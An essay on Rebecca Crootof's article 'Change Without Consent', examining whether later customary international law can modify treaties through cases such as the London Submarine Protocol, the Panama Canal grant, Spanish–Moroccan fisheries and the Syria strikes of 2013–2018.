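# Rebecca Crootof's "Change Without Consent": how customary law modifies treaties, and what this means for new weapons

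## Treaties, custom and the accepted ways to change a treaty

Rebecca Crootof's *Change Without Consent* (2016) is an article in the Yale Journal of International Law about treaties that no longer match the conduct of the states that joined them. Sometimes a state openly violates a treaty's text and other states do not call the act unlawful. The conduct, Crootof writes, "is accepted and thus apparently acceptable." In such cases, she argues, customary international law that developed after the treaty can change it without the parties' explicit consent. Her examples include submarine warfare and the width of territorial seas.

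Crootof is a professor at the University of Richmond who works on technology law, international law and torts (the law of civil wrongs). Her Yale doctoral dissertation, *Keeping Pace: New Technology and the Evolution of International Law*, examines how technology changes the international legal order, partly by creating a need for new regulation and partly by altering how the sources of international governance develop and interact, according to the University of Richmond School of Law's profile, *Rebecca Crootof*. "Change Without Consent", published in 2016, is about how two of those sources, treaty and custom, interact. Its abstract does not mention autonomous weapons, which Crootof has written about separately since 2015.

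### Treaty and custom

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that join it, called its parties. Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law that forms when states generally behave in a certain way (state practice) and accept that the law requires or permits the behavior (*opinio juris*). Both elements are necessary, so warships that regularly salute each other only out of politeness do not create a rule of custom.

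Treaties tend to freeze the law when they are adopted, as Binder observes in *Change and the Law of Treaties* (2024), while custom changes with reality. Custom has no amendment procedure and needs none. Johnston (2024) explains that lawyers apply the same two-element test to identify a customary rule for the first time, to decide whether a different rule has replaced it, and to work out how it applies to a particular situation. With a treaty, these would be the separate operations of creation, modification and interpretation.

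A general rule of custom also binds states that said nothing while it formed. A state can avoid being bound only as a persistent objector, by opposing the rule openly and consistently while it is forming. Bederman (2010), in *The Death of Customary International Law*, describes a presumption that states must protest "loud and often." Estreicher (2010) notes that, on the conventional account, objecting to a rule after it has formed counts as a violation, even though such objections are a principal means of changing custom.

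No treaty or ordinary custom may depart from the few rules known as peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*, such as the ban on slavery. The draft article that Schwelb discusses in *Some Aspects of International Jus Cogens* makes a treaty void if it conflicts with one of these norms. Only a later peremptory norm can modify an existing one.

Below that level, treaty and custom have no fixed rank. Mustafa Kamil Yasseen said so in June 1966 as chairman of the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that was then drafting a code of treaty law. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 866th meeting* (1966), he told his colleagues that nobody could say a treaty always took precedence over custom, and that the answer depended on the substance of the rules.

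Lawyers usually settle a clash between rules of equal rank by preferring the later rule or the more specific one. When two states make a treaty that departs from existing custom, the treaty is both later and more specific, so it prevails under either principle. When the custom comes after the treaty, the two principles conflict. For example, two neighbors might agree by treaty that each may fish up to six miles from the other's coast, and thirty years later a general custom might allow every coastal state to keep foreign boats twelve miles out. The custom is later, but the treaty is more specific. Antonio de Luna, a member of the International Law Commission, raised this difficulty in 1966, noting that the parties to a treaty might help to form a new custom without intending to give up the special rule between themselves. Neither principle can settle such a case without some view of what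 the parties intended, so the argument still depends on consent.

### The three traditional routes

Crootof names three traditional methods of changing a treaty: formal amendment, supersession by a later treaty, and adaptive interpretation. These worked well enough when most treaties were bilateral and custom was static. She argues that today they cannot resolve every conflict between a treaty's text and states' conduct, "largely because they require the consent of all state parties."

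Formal amendment changes a treaty's text. The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Unless a treaty has its own procedure, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. A uniform change therefore needs every party's consent, and if one refuses, it remains bound by the old text and the treaty has two versions. Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, remarks that the Convention's article on amendment does little more than set out the position of states unwilling to accept an amendment. Some treaties don't require unanimity. Two thirds of the UN's members can amend the Charter for all members, but the two thirds must include the five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of those five has a veto. The need for approval from national legislatures adds further delay. At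 the conference that negotiated the Convention, the Philippine delegate pointed out that his country could not modify a treaty without its Senate's approval (UN Conference on the Law of Treaties, *38th meeting of the Committee of the Whole*, 1968).

Supersession replaces the old treaty with a new one on the same subject. The replacement is complete only if every party to the old treaty joins the new one. If some stay out, the old treaty still governs their relations with all the other parties. States that the old rule suits are the most likely to stay out, and there will usually be some. The Dutch delegate told the UN Conference on the Law of Treaties that when treaty provisions no longer meet the needs of some parties, they often still satisfy others. A smaller group may change the rule among themselves, within limits and after notifying the other parties, but this doesn't change the other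 parties' rights or obligations.

Adaptive interpretation keeps a treaty's text but reads it in a new way to fit new circumstances. The parties don't have to sign anything new because their consent comes from the original bargain, which, as Binder explains, must cover the new reading. Courts look for signs that the parties expected a term to evolve, such as a generic word like "commerce" in a treaty of indefinite duration. They also consider the parties' later practice where it establishes agreement on what the treaty means. That practice must involve all the parties, which Binder thinks makes it less useful. The treaty's wording also limits how far courts can reinterpret it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in 1950 that its duty was to interpret treaties, not to revise them.

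The law of armed conflict offers an example of how far interpretation can soften a treaty rule. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, states must release and repatriate prisoners of war "without delay" once active hostilities end. The drafters deliberately gave no weight to a prisoner's wish to stay, because a captor might invent such wishes as a pretext for holding people. The International Committee of the Red Cross nevertheless made its help conditional on asking each prisoner in private, and states accepted the condition. According to the commentary to the International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), this practice suggests that the duty to repatriate is not absolute. The commentary does not conclude that states may never send a prisoner home unwillingly. The British military manual goes a little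 further, stating that prisoners "should not" be sent back against their will. The text of the rule contains no exceptions, but the Commission still treats this softening as interpretation.

### Reinterpretation or modification?

Lawyers use "amendment" for a change in a treaty's words and "modification" for a change in how it operates without a change in its words. A sub-committee of AALCO, the organization through which Asian and African states consult on international law, made this distinction when it reviewed the Commission's drafts. It is harder to distinguish modification from interpretation, since neither changes the text.

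The UN Security Council's voting rule is the usual example. Under article 27(3) of the Charter, the Council's substantive decisions need nine affirmative votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members." The Council has long passed resolutions with one or more permanent members abstaining, although the text alone suggests that all five must vote yes.

In 1970 the Security Council asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. Two permanent members abstained on the request, and South Africa argued that the resolution was therefore invalid and that the Court had no power to answer. The Court rejected this argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971). It found that the Council's presidents and members, particularly the permanent members, had long "consistently and uniformly" treated voluntary abstention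 as no bar to adoption. A permanent member that wanted to stop a resolution had only to vote against it. The Court added that the practice had continued unchanged after states amended article 27 in 1965, and that UN members had generally accepted it.

The International Court of Justice wrote that the Council had "interpreted" the rule. That label is defensible, because a state that could have blocked a resolution and chose not to has, in a sense, concurred. But the judges barely discussed the word "concurring." They relied on long, uniform practice and general acceptance, which come close to the two elements of custom. They also did not check that every party to the Charter had agreed, and the party before them plainly had not. Advocates of modification by custom can therefore cite the case as easily as advocates of flexible interpretation can.

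Sir Humphrey Waldock, the British jurist in charge of the International Law Commission's drafts on treaty law, thought modification was undeniable in some cases. He cited the dispute between Cambodia and Thailand over the temple of Preah Vihear. The treaty put their boundary along the watershed, but in one area the boundary had unquestionably departed from that line. Waldock told the Commission that if this was not modification, the word had lost its meaning. He conceded that the label hardly mattered when a treaty had only two parties. It matters when there are many, because some may follow the new practice while others keep to the text, and those who keep to the text need to know whether the treaty they joined is still the one in force.

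### What the Vienna Convention leaves out

The Vienna Convention has been in force since 1980 and had 119 parties in May 2026. It covers amendment, conflicts between successive treaties, interpretation, and the voiding of treaties that violate peremptory norms. It has no article on modification by later practice or later custom. Klabbers attributes its gaps partly to its drafters, who knew private law better than public law and thought of a treaty as a contract between states. In his view, the Convention suits simple bargains better than complicated undertakings.

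However, omitting something does not prohibit it. Article 42, quoted in *Treaty Denunciation and "Withdrawal" from Customary International Law*, allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave it, only on grounds found in the treaty or the Convention. This restriction applies to termination and withdrawal, not modification. The Convention's preamble also leaves to custom any matter the Convention does not regulate.

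For a time, the Commission's drafts allowed later custom to modify a treaty. Under draft article 68 of the 1964 text, the operation of a treaty could change through a later treaty, through the parties' later practice if it established their agreement, or through "the subsequent emergence of a new rule of customary law" on the same matters that bound all the parties. Three governments asked the Commission to delete the provision on custom. Britain objected that no one could fix the moment at which a new custom emerged. Waldock was not persuaded, reasoning that custom exists even when it is hard to date. But he accepted another British objection, that the provision took too little account of the will of the parties, and in June 1966 he proposed to drop it.

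Any theory that custom can modify treaties has to answer an argument made in the International Law Commission. Roberto Ago of Italy said that, peremptory norms aside, the parties to a treaty may continue to deal with one another on terms different from those of general custom. A new custom would therefore leave their treaty unchanged unless they agreed to bring it into line. Senjin Tsuruoka of Japan argued that either the new custom was peremptory, meaning that no state could depart from it, and another article already dealt with it, or states could depart from it and the treaty stood. But this argument treats the older treaty as a deliberate departure from the custom, which it cannot have been, because the custom did not exist when the states made the treaty.

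Some members disagreed with the deletion. Erik Castrén of Finland wanted to keep the part on custom, and Abdullah El-Erian of Egypt wanted to keep the whole article. Summing up without judging the merits, Waldock said that the Commission had only "scratched the surface" of the relationship between treaty and custom, and that the draft had handled it in a "somewhat perfunctory manner."

Only modification by practice went forward to the UN Conference on the Law of Treaties in Vienna, as draft article 38. On 25 April 1968 states voted to delete it by 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions. In the debate, the American delegate worried that vice-consuls and third secretaries might misread a treaty and end up changing it without their governments' knowledge. Guinea's delegate feared for a minority of parties that kept to the text while the majority drifted away from it. Uruguay's delegate pointed out that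 a practice contrary to a treaty is a breach until it becomes a modification, and asked who would identify when that happened. Argentina's delegate answered that if all the parties agree to apply a treaty differently, there is no violation to complain of. That is correct when all the parties agree, but it doesn't address Guinea's concern about a minority that keeps to the original text.

Opposition to the idea was weaker than the margin of the vote suggests. Israel's delegate voted for deletion because he thought other articles covered the rule, and he did not deny that it existed. Poland's delegate accepted that unanimous practice could modify a treaty but thought the matter did not belong in a convention on written agreements. Other delegates, including Tanzania's, denied that there was any such rule. The conference took no decision on later custom, which one speaker at the previous meeting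 had said was outside the scope of the convention.

The Commission returned to later practice half a century afterwards, in conclusions that the General Assembly annexed to a resolution in December 2018, two years after Crootof's article. Conclusion 7 of the General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) sets a presumption that parties who adopt a practice in applying a treaty intend to interpret it, not to amend or modify it. It adds that the possibility of modifying a treaty through the parties' practice "has not been generally recognized." Chigara takes a looser view of treaties, arguing that recent examples of how states implement them do not support the picture of treaties as solemn oaths.

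The presumption gives governments a reason to present almost any departure from a treaty's text as an interpretation of it. Conclusion 10 makes this easier, because a party's silence may count as acceptance of a practice "when the circumstances call for some reaction." Silence has a similar effect in the formation of custom, where a state that fails to object is bound by the new rule. An adaptive interpretation can therefore rest on little actual consent. Conclusion 7 is "without prejudice" to the rules on modifying treaties under customary international law, so it does not rule out Crootof's argument that later custom can modify a treaty, but does not endorse it either.

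## Crootof's argument that later custom can modify a treaty

The International Law Commission left open whether custom can modify an earlier treaty. Crootof argues that it can, and that scholars have largely ignored this way for treaties to evolve. Her argument has four steps:

1. Some treaties have provisions that states openly act against while other states accept the conduct as lawful.
2. Formal amendment, supersession and adaptive interpretation cannot plausibly explain every such case.
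3. Custom that developed after the treaty can explain the remaining cases.
4. A change made in this way is legitimate even though some parties never agreed to it.

Historical examples can support the first three steps, but they can't prove the last one alone. It is a claim about legal authority, and a practice can be widespread without binding a state that rejected it. Crootof proposes a doctrinal explanation for this step, and any such explanation has to address what other writers have said about consent.

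Custom can expand states' treaty rights and obligations as well as reduce them, and Crootof's historical evidence includes both kinds of change. A single change can do both, since a wider fishing zone for one state gives another state's boats a new duty to stay out. According to *From Treaty to Custom*, leading actors in the law of armed conflict turned to custom after the contested 1977 negotiations on additions to the Geneva Conventions, and the body of rules grew considerably. It is unclear how far states accept the enlarged rules. They are therefore doubtful examples for Crootof, because a supposed rule that states have not accepted is not custom and cannot change a treaty.

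### Panama and the Moroccan fisheries

Crootof opens with four treaties that are hard to reconcile with what states did later: the UN Charter, with its ban on force, a grant of rights over the Panama Canal, a fisheries convention, and a rule on submarines.

Under article III of the 1903 canal convention, reproduced in American Heritage's *Treaty Provisions*, Panama granted the United States the rights it would have in the Canal Zone "if it were the sovereign." *Panama Canal Treaties* describes Panama as keeping only "nominal sovereignty." Panamanian governments always denied that they had ceded the territory, and amending treaties in 1936 and 1955 did not settle the dispute. In January 1964, 21 Panamanians and 3 Americans died in riots over the display of the American flag. The next year, the two countries' presidents jointly called for abrogating the 1903 treaty.

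A later treaty explains the end of this grant better than custom does. In 1977 the United States and Panama agreed to supersede the old convention with agreements that abolished the Canal Zone and transferred the canal to Panama at the end of 1999. Crootof's introduction does not name the custom that she says displaced the grant. The most likely candidate is the right of peoples to self-determination, which took hold during decolonization and conflicts with permanent foreign control of a strip across another country.

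Custom may still help to explain why the United States agreed to negotiate, which would fit a more modest theory. In a 1994 study of treaty and custom, Kontou argued that new custom may abrogate the obligations of an earlier treaty, and that in certain special situations a state may appeal to new custom to support a right to renegotiate. Panama's case looks like renegotiation, because the old text stayed in place until the parties replaced it, even though one of them had long thought it unjust.

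In a 1969 fisheries convention that was meant to be permanent, Spain and Morocco set the limit of their territorial seas at twelve miles. The later rule is probably the exclusive economic zone, in which a coastal state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Morocco claimed such a zone in 1981, and in 1985 the International Court of Justice found that the zone had become part of customary law. Twelve miles is still the general maximum for a territorial sea, but the zone changed the status of the waters beyond that limit, where Spanish boats had been free to fish.

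Custom explains the change better in this case than in Panama, but only until both states joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention provides for the same zone, so a treaty now explains the change equally well. Spain also bargained with Morocco for access to its waters during the 1980s. A state that pays to fish in a zone has arguably consented to it, so the case is a weak example of change without consent.

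### Submarines and merchant ships

The submarine rule is a better test because no later treaty replaced it. Mallison and Mallison trace its history in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*. By tradition, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship before capturing it, and could normally sink it only after moving the people aboard to safety. German submarines ignored this procedure in the First World War, while Britain and the United States insisted that it still applied. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing the submarine. The other delegations deplored Germany's conduct but wanted to keep the weapon, and a draft treaty on its use failed after France refused to ratify it.

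States tried again in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Most of that treaty ended in 1936, but they kept article 22 in effect indefinitely through a separate agreement, the London Protocol. The article required submarines to follow the same rules as surface vessels. A warship could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather allowed and land or another vessel was near.

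A submarine could hardly do this. It had no room for another ship's crew, and surfacing to give a warning exposed it to gunfire. A 1938 British handbook added to the danger by letting merchant captains fire first on a submarine once the enemy had adopted a policy of sinking without warning, and Britain later told them that the enemy had done so. Rescue was dangerous too. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the troopship *Laconia*, found that 1,800 Italian prisoners had been aboard, and radioed for help, promising not to attack ships that came. An American aircraft bombed the submarine while it was towing lifeboats. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarine force, then ordered his captains to stop rescuing survivors.

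By then unrestricted submarine warfare was general practice. Germany had written the Protocol into its naval code, but by 17 October 1939 it had ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships. It also declared much of the North Atlantic an operational zone where it took no responsibility for damage to shipping. On 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Chief of Naval Operations ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Robert Tucker, in a study for the Naval War College, found that neither navy in the Pacific tried to observe the Protocol.

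Prosecutors at Nuremberg charged Dönitz with waging submarine warfare contrary to the Protocol. The tribunal declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships. But it found that his order to sink neutral ships without warning in the operational zones violated the Protocol, because the states that made the Protocol had known of such zones from the previous war and had included no exception for them. The tribunal did not base his ten-year sentence on this violation, because the United States had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare.

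The judgment supports Crootof's argument less than one might expect. The tribunal treated the Protocol as law in force. The practice of 1914–18 had not modified the rule, because states restated it afterwards, and in the tribunal's view six more years of practice had not made it lawful to attack neutral shipping in the operational zones. A tribunal can decline to punish one side for what the other side also did, as a matter of fairness between enemies, without finding that the conduct was lawful. Only the acquittal over armed merchant ships suggests that the rule had narrowed, and that acquittal has another explanation.

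Mallison and Mallison think the wartime practice interpreted the Protocol and did not change it. The jurists who drafted the 1930 text recorded that "merchant vessel" did not cover a ship "at the moment participating in hostilities" in a way that made it lose its immunity. In the Mallisons' view, ships that sailed in naval convoys or had orders to attack submarines had joined the war effort, and the navies on both sides read the rule in the same way. This interpretation works well for an armed freighter in a convoy, but less well for the American order of December 1941, which applied to Japanese shipping regardless of what each vessel was doing. The words "at the moment" also suggest taking part in a particular action, which is much narrower than contributing to an enemy's economy. An interpretation broad enough to cover everything the navies did would leave little of the original protection.

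The Protocol has never been repealed. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, holds submarines to the same rules as surface ships. It also lists conduct that makes an enemy merchant ship a lawful target, such as sailing under convoy of enemy warships. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations derives a submarine's duties from both the Protocol and the customary practice of belligerents during and after the Second World War. Submarines must still provide for the safety of passengers and crew, but the handbook makes exceptions for ships that are armed or in convoy, and for ships that sustain the enemy's war effort where compliance would endanger the submarine. This is close to what Crootof describes, because later custom supplies exceptions that are not in the treaty's text. But one government's manual does not show by itself that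 states generally accept the exceptions.

### How modification differs from violation

Widespread practice cannot show that a treaty has changed, since many states may simply be breaking it. During the Second World War, for example, three navies killed shipwreck survivors. In March 1943 the commander of a Japanese submarine force ordered the complete destruction of the crews of sunken ships. That month, after the Battle of the Bismarck Sea, American aircraft and torpedo boats killed Japanese survivors in boats and rafts, and the United States never investigated its own forces. A year later Heinz Eck, a German submarine captain, had his men fire on survivors of the Greek steamer *Peleus* for about five hours.

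Nobody concludes that this practice modified the duty to spare the shipwrecked. A British military court condemned Eck and two of his officers to death, the Tokyo tribunal called the Japanese conduct illegal, and in 1949 states strengthened the duty to search for and protect survivors. The practice differs from sinking without warning mainly in *opinio juris*, because governments came to defend attacks on armed or convoyed merchant ships as lawful but did not claim a right to kill survivors.

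How a government justifies its conduct therefore matters as much as the conduct. Johnston (2022), in *The impact of the coexistence of multiple norms from different sources*, quotes the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment that if a state defends itself by appealing to exceptions within a rule, its attitude confirms the rule. A government that says "the ship was armed, so the Protocol did not protect it" is relying on the old law. It would be proposing a new one if it said that submarines need no longer warn any enemy merchant ship. Other governments must then accept the proposal as law, and their silence is poor evidence of acceptance if they did not know what they were expected to answer. The American order of 1941 remained classified until 1960, so other states could see the sinkings but could not learn from the order what the United States believed the law to be.

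Johnston also places the burden of proof on those who say the law has changed. Language that fits both the old rule and the new one is not enough. By that standard, the case for modification of the submarine rule rests mainly on what governments have written since 1945. The wartime sinkings provide the practice but little evidence of what states thought the law was.

### The treaty as the more specific rule

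Even where a new custom exists, it may not change the treaty. Johnston, writing about the UN Charter, argues that, peremptory norms aside, conflicting custom cannot modify treaty norms and the Charter prevails among UN members as the more specific law. She notes that Tom Ruys, in a 2010 book on self-defense, allows later custom to modify the Charter, which she thinks gives custom too much weight. In her view, treaty and custom have separate conditions for change, and a lawyer who claims that the law has changed must show that both sets are met.

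Johnston does accept, however, that later practice can support a reading of the Charter that departs from its words, including changes that some writers call "de facto amendments", provided that all the parties agree, even if only by acquiescence. She and Crootof thus both allow a treaty to operate in a way that its text does not suggest. They disagree about whether one party can prevent this by openly refusing.

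The strength of the objection depends on the treaty. The London Protocol has a weak claim to special status, because the parties presented its contents as "established rules of International Law" and tied submarines to the rules for surface vessels. They were recording the general law, so a change in that law clearly bears on what they agreed. In Johnston's terms, the link to the surface rules resembles a *renvoi*, a reference in one legal norm to another outside it. The content of such a reference can change while the text stays the same. The Protocol's detailed provision on passengers and crew is harder to read this way. The objection is stronger for a bargain such as the Spanish–Moroccan convention, in which two neighbors settled their own affairs and called the result permanent.

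### Consent and national ratification

In *The Consent Problem in International Law*, Guzman describes the trade-off in requiring consent. It gives each state the greatest protection, because a government can avoid a change it dislikes by withholding consent, but it also lets one state hold up a change that nearly all the others need.

A defense of change without consent can start from ordinary custom, which already binds states that said nothing while it formed. If custom can bind a silent state that had no obligation before, it is not obvious why an old treaty should make the state immune. Opponents answer that the state relied on the treaty. It accepted limits on its own conduct in return for limits on other states, and now the limits on those states have changed. *Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law* begins by observing that custom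 appears to challenge the central role of consent. Modification by custom strengthens this challenge because it removes something that a state had obtained by consent.

A party that objects to the new custom in time, and persistently, presumably keeps its rights under the old text. The treaty then has two versions, as it does when a party refuses an amendment. Custom-based modification avoids this only when the unwilling parties stay quiet, and Crootof's theory has its greatest practical effect on those parties. They may also be unable to escape the change by leaving the treaty, because they would still have to obey the custom that modified it. Bradley and Gulati (2010), in *Withdrawing from International Custom*, point out that states can often leave treaties unilaterally, but on the conventional view can never withdraw from custom.

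Some writers try to keep the consent requirement by loosening it. Chigara (2021), in *Treaty-text Loyalists' Burden with Subsequent State Practice*, proposes an "elastic" consent, in which states agree to a framework when they adopt a treaty and later confirm or correct its content through practice. One of Chigara's examples comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization. In September 2000, two of its governing bodies decided unanimously not to meet again and three others resolved to dissolve themselves, without having to amend the treaties that had established them. The example is persuasive because nobody seems to have objected. Elastic consent is less persuasive when a party resists, because other states' practice reveals only their own intentions.

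Buga (2018), in *Modification of Treaties by Subsequent Practice*, is closer to Crootof. She argues that practice that begins as interpretation can move so far from the text that it modifies the treaty, and that it can also create new custom that affects earlier treaties. Deciding when interpretation has become modification, she adds, itself requires interpretation. Buga relies mainly on the parties' own practice, which can show how they now understand their treaty, while Crootof relies on general custom, which can form even if some of the parties take no part. Kontou's account differs from both in its result, since abrogation ends an obligation, while on Crootof's account the treaty continues with different content. If custom had abrogated the London Protocol, no merchant ship would keep its protection under that treaty, whereas a modified Protocol would still protect an unarmed merchant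 ship sailing alone.

A separate objection concerns national parliaments. Marcelo Kohen, whom Chigara quotes, argues that the signature, parliamentary approval and ratification of a treaty cannot give way to a reading of "some activity on the ground." Chigara replies that treaties are hurried compromises that do not deserve such reverence. In Rome in 1998, negotiators had about a month to resolve some 1,400 bracketed disagreements over the International Criminal Court. This is a fair point about diplomats, but it does not answer Kohen's objection, because parliaments vote on the finished text, however chaotic its drafting was. Chigara also points out that states can vary their treaty obligations through reservations. But a reservation is a formal written statement, usually made on joining, that a legislature can read before voting.

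A better reply is that custom already binds states without their legislatures' approval. Governments help to make it through their conduct and statements, and silence can have legal effects too. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a parliament that voted for a particular duty has a stronger grievance when that duty changes than one that never voted at all. Kohen objects to the modification of treaties by practice, but the same complaint applies to adaptive interpretation, which can also change what a treaty requires without a new vote.

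### Starting with a breach

When a rule already exists, new custom usually begins with conduct that the rule forbids. Cannizzaro (2024) connects this problem with a dilemma from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen. Conduct that follows the old custom keeps it alive, but actors who depart from it cannot sincerely believe that the law allows what they are doing, and without that belief they are merely breaking the rule. Anthony D'Amato accepted in 1971 that custom can change only "by giving legal effect to departures from preceding customary norms," as quoted by Meyer in *How Different Are Treaties and Modern Customary International Law?* The problem is worse with a treaty, because the first state to depart from it also breaks a written promise.

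The dilemma is less severe if acceptance can come after the conduct. The first state may act in breach, or in the mistaken belief that it has a right, and its act may serve as a proposal that other states accept or reject. Once enough of them treat the conduct as lawful, later acts have *opinio juris*. The early acts remain breaches, so a captain who sank a protected ship in 1940 could not defend himself with a custom that formed in 1960. The theory therefore requires someone to break the law first and bear the consequences, which is easier for powerful states than for weak ones. It also rewards violators who persuade others to follow.

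How much law-breaking it takes for custom to modify a treaty depends on how many states are parties to it. When a treaty has few parties, other states can build a new practice without breaching it, and general custom may change while the treaty's text stays the same. Almost every state is a party to the UN Charter, so new custom permitting force that the Charter forbids would have to come mainly from states that are violating the Charter or claiming that an exception already covers them. Under *Nicaragua*, such claims tend to strengthen the prohibition.

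## Syria and the claim that arguing from custom restrains states

Crootof's case study is about the UN Charter, the hardest treaty for her theory. Article 2(4) forbids members to use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in a way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter makes exceptions only for force that the Security Council authorizes and for self-defense against an armed attack. Neither exception covers humanitarian intervention without the Council's approval, in which one state attacks another to protect the other state's people.

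In August 2013 the Syrian government used chemical weapons in Ghouta, near Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people by the American count. Syria had not attacked the United States, and its ally Russia could veto any authorization by the UN Security Council. President Obama sought support for a limited strike, failed to get it from Congress, and accepted a Russian-brokered deal under which Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Crootof uses the dispute over whether American intervention would have been legal to ask how a state can argue that a treaty provision does not bind it.

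### Two arguments for the same strike

A government could argue that the Charter, properly read, already permits the strike. *The Use of Force against Syria* (de Beer and Tladi, 2019) describes and rejects the usual version of this argument, which relies on the qualifying words in article 2(4). On this reading, a missile strike on a chemical weapons depot takes no territory and overthrows no government, and protecting civilians is consistent with the UN's purposes. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, took a related position on the law site Just Security in 2013. He criticized what he called "per se illegality", the view that any intervention other than self-defense is unlawful without a Security Council resolution.

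The government must show that the words can have this meaning, but it need not persuade anyone before it acts. As Johnston notes, states are the first to interpret and apply international law, and the Charter does not say whose interpretation is final. The government needs the agreement of all the members only if the text is not enough and it has to rely on their later practice. Governments therefore have a good reason to insist that the text is enough.

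A disputed reading of the UN Charter prevailed in 1950, when the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. The resolution gave the Assembly a role when a veto blocks the Security Council. The five opponents read the Charter differently but did not have the votes to stop the Assembly from acting on its own reading. Johnston thinks the Assembly read the text correctly, but she points out that even a bad interpretation may prevail if its opponents can't challenge it effectively.

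Reinterpreting the Charter also sets a broad precedent, because it implies that the Charter has permitted such strikes since 1945, and every other member can rely on the new reading immediately. Russia said it was protecting threatened populations when it invaded Georgia in 2008, and a government that has stretched article 2(4) for its own purposes has little standing to object to such a claim.

Alternatively, the government can concede that the text forbids the strike and argue that later custom has created an exception. It must then prove general practice and *opinio juris*. The Atlantic Council's *The Legal Case against Using Force in Syria* replies to three writers who favored intervention. It says that they needed "extensive and virtually uniform" practice, a phrase from the International Court of Justice, and could not point to any.

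The government must also show that custom can change the Charter at all. Dapo Akande, an international lawyer quoted in the Opinio Juris blog post *Trump vs. International Law* (2018), observes that a customary right of humanitarian intervention implies that custom can "prevail over or modify" the Charter's ban on force. Crootof's theory supports that premise, but it cannot make up for a lack of state practice, and Akande doubts that there is enough.

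An argument from custom has to persuade a large and varied group of states, though not every one of them. It leaves a narrower precedent, because the exception extends only as far as other states have accepted it. They might accept strikes on chemical weapons sites but not the removal of a government. The argument is also riskier, because a government that concedes the meaning of the text and then fails to prove the custom has more or less admitted that it broke the Charter.

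### The consensus-building claim

Crootof writes that reinterpreting a treaty "may actually encourage states to act unilaterally," whereas a state that argues from custom will have to cooperate with others and build consensus. She calls this somewhat counterintuitive, because the method that can change a treaty without every party's consent requires "more consensus-respecting conduct." A government can publish a new reading of a treaty on its own, but it needs other states to create a general practice.

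The claim is doubtful as a comparison of legal requirements because, if Johnston is right, reinterpreting the Charter through practice requires all its members to agree, which is more than ordinary custom requires. The claim makes more sense as a prediction about what governments do when no court is likely to check their arguments. It assumes that a government chooses its legal argument before it acts, cares whether the argument succeeds, and works to make it succeed. A government that only wants something to say at the Security Council can assert a custom as quickly as a new interpretation of the Charter.

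Consensus-building restrains a state only if it comes before the attack. Johnston explains that governments' statements may count as practice as well as evidence of *opinio juris*, so a state could ask the General Assembly to declare an exception before using force. But custom also forms when a state acts and waits for others to react. A government that hopes to start a new rule therefore has a reason to attack before seeking consensus, and the argument from custom can encourage the unilateral conduct that Crootof expects it to discourage.

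Governments may also give no legal argument at all, and that is what the United States did the year after Crootof's article appeared.

### What governments said in 2017 and 2018

On 4 April 2017 a nerve gas attack killed more than 70 people in the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun. Two days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. President Trump spoke of a "vital national security interest" in deterring the use of chemical weapons, but his administration gave no legal justification for the strike. Britain, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Turkey supported the strike anyway, while Russia called it aggression. If a government can get that much support without a legal argument, it has little incentive to do the work of arguing from custom.

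NATO had set an example in 1999, when it bombed Serbia to stop the persecution of Kosovo's Albanians. Its members could not agree on a legal basis, so they listed their reasons without making a legal claim, partly to limit the precedent. A 2017 post on Just Security argues that intervening without a legal claim is more likely to erode the ban on force than a narrow exception would be. It also rejects the view that custom can never change a treaty. In *Humanitarian Intervention*, Koh asked whether states could live with a situation in which such interventions seem to occur regularly without formal legal justification.

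The next strike had more legal argument behind it. On 14 April 2018, a week after a suspected chemical attack in the Damascus suburb of Douma, the United States, Britain and France attacked three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons program. Britain alone expressly relied on humanitarian intervention, and it set three conditions:

- convincing evidence, generally accepted by the international community, of extreme and urgent humanitarian distress on a large scale
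- no practicable alternative to force if lives are to be saved
- force that is necessary and proportionate to the relief of suffering, and strictly limited in time and scope

France told the Security Council that the action was in line with the UN's objectives and values. The United States called it "justified, legitimate and proportionate."

Even Britain did not clearly choose between the two arguments in Crootof's comparison. It said that international law permits such action "on an exceptional basis" but not whether the permission comes from the Charter or from custom. Johnston finds the statement vague and presumes it is a new interpretation of article 2(4). The three governments acted together and defended themselves before the Council, but they struck before international inspectors had investigated in Douma, and Algeria, among others, said they should have waited. The case is therefore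 a poor test of whether arguing from custom restrains a state. It does show that a government can get some of the benefits of a legal argument without specifying what it would have to prove.

### Did the strikes create new custom?

Michael Scharf, an American international lawyer, thinks the 2018 strikes may have changed the law almost at once. He uses the term "Grotian moment", after the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, for a development in which new custom emerges with unusual speed and acceptance. Just Security's *The Syrian War's Forcing Effect on International Law* reviews a book in which Scharf, Milena Sterio and Paul Williams apply the idea to Syria. They stress that several states acted together, offered humanitarian intervention as a legal rationale, met little opposition, and were enforcing the ban on chemical weapons, which is a peremptory norm. The reviewer finds this convincing. Scharf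 had earlier made this argument more cautiously and warned against extending it beyond repeated chemical attacks on civilians.

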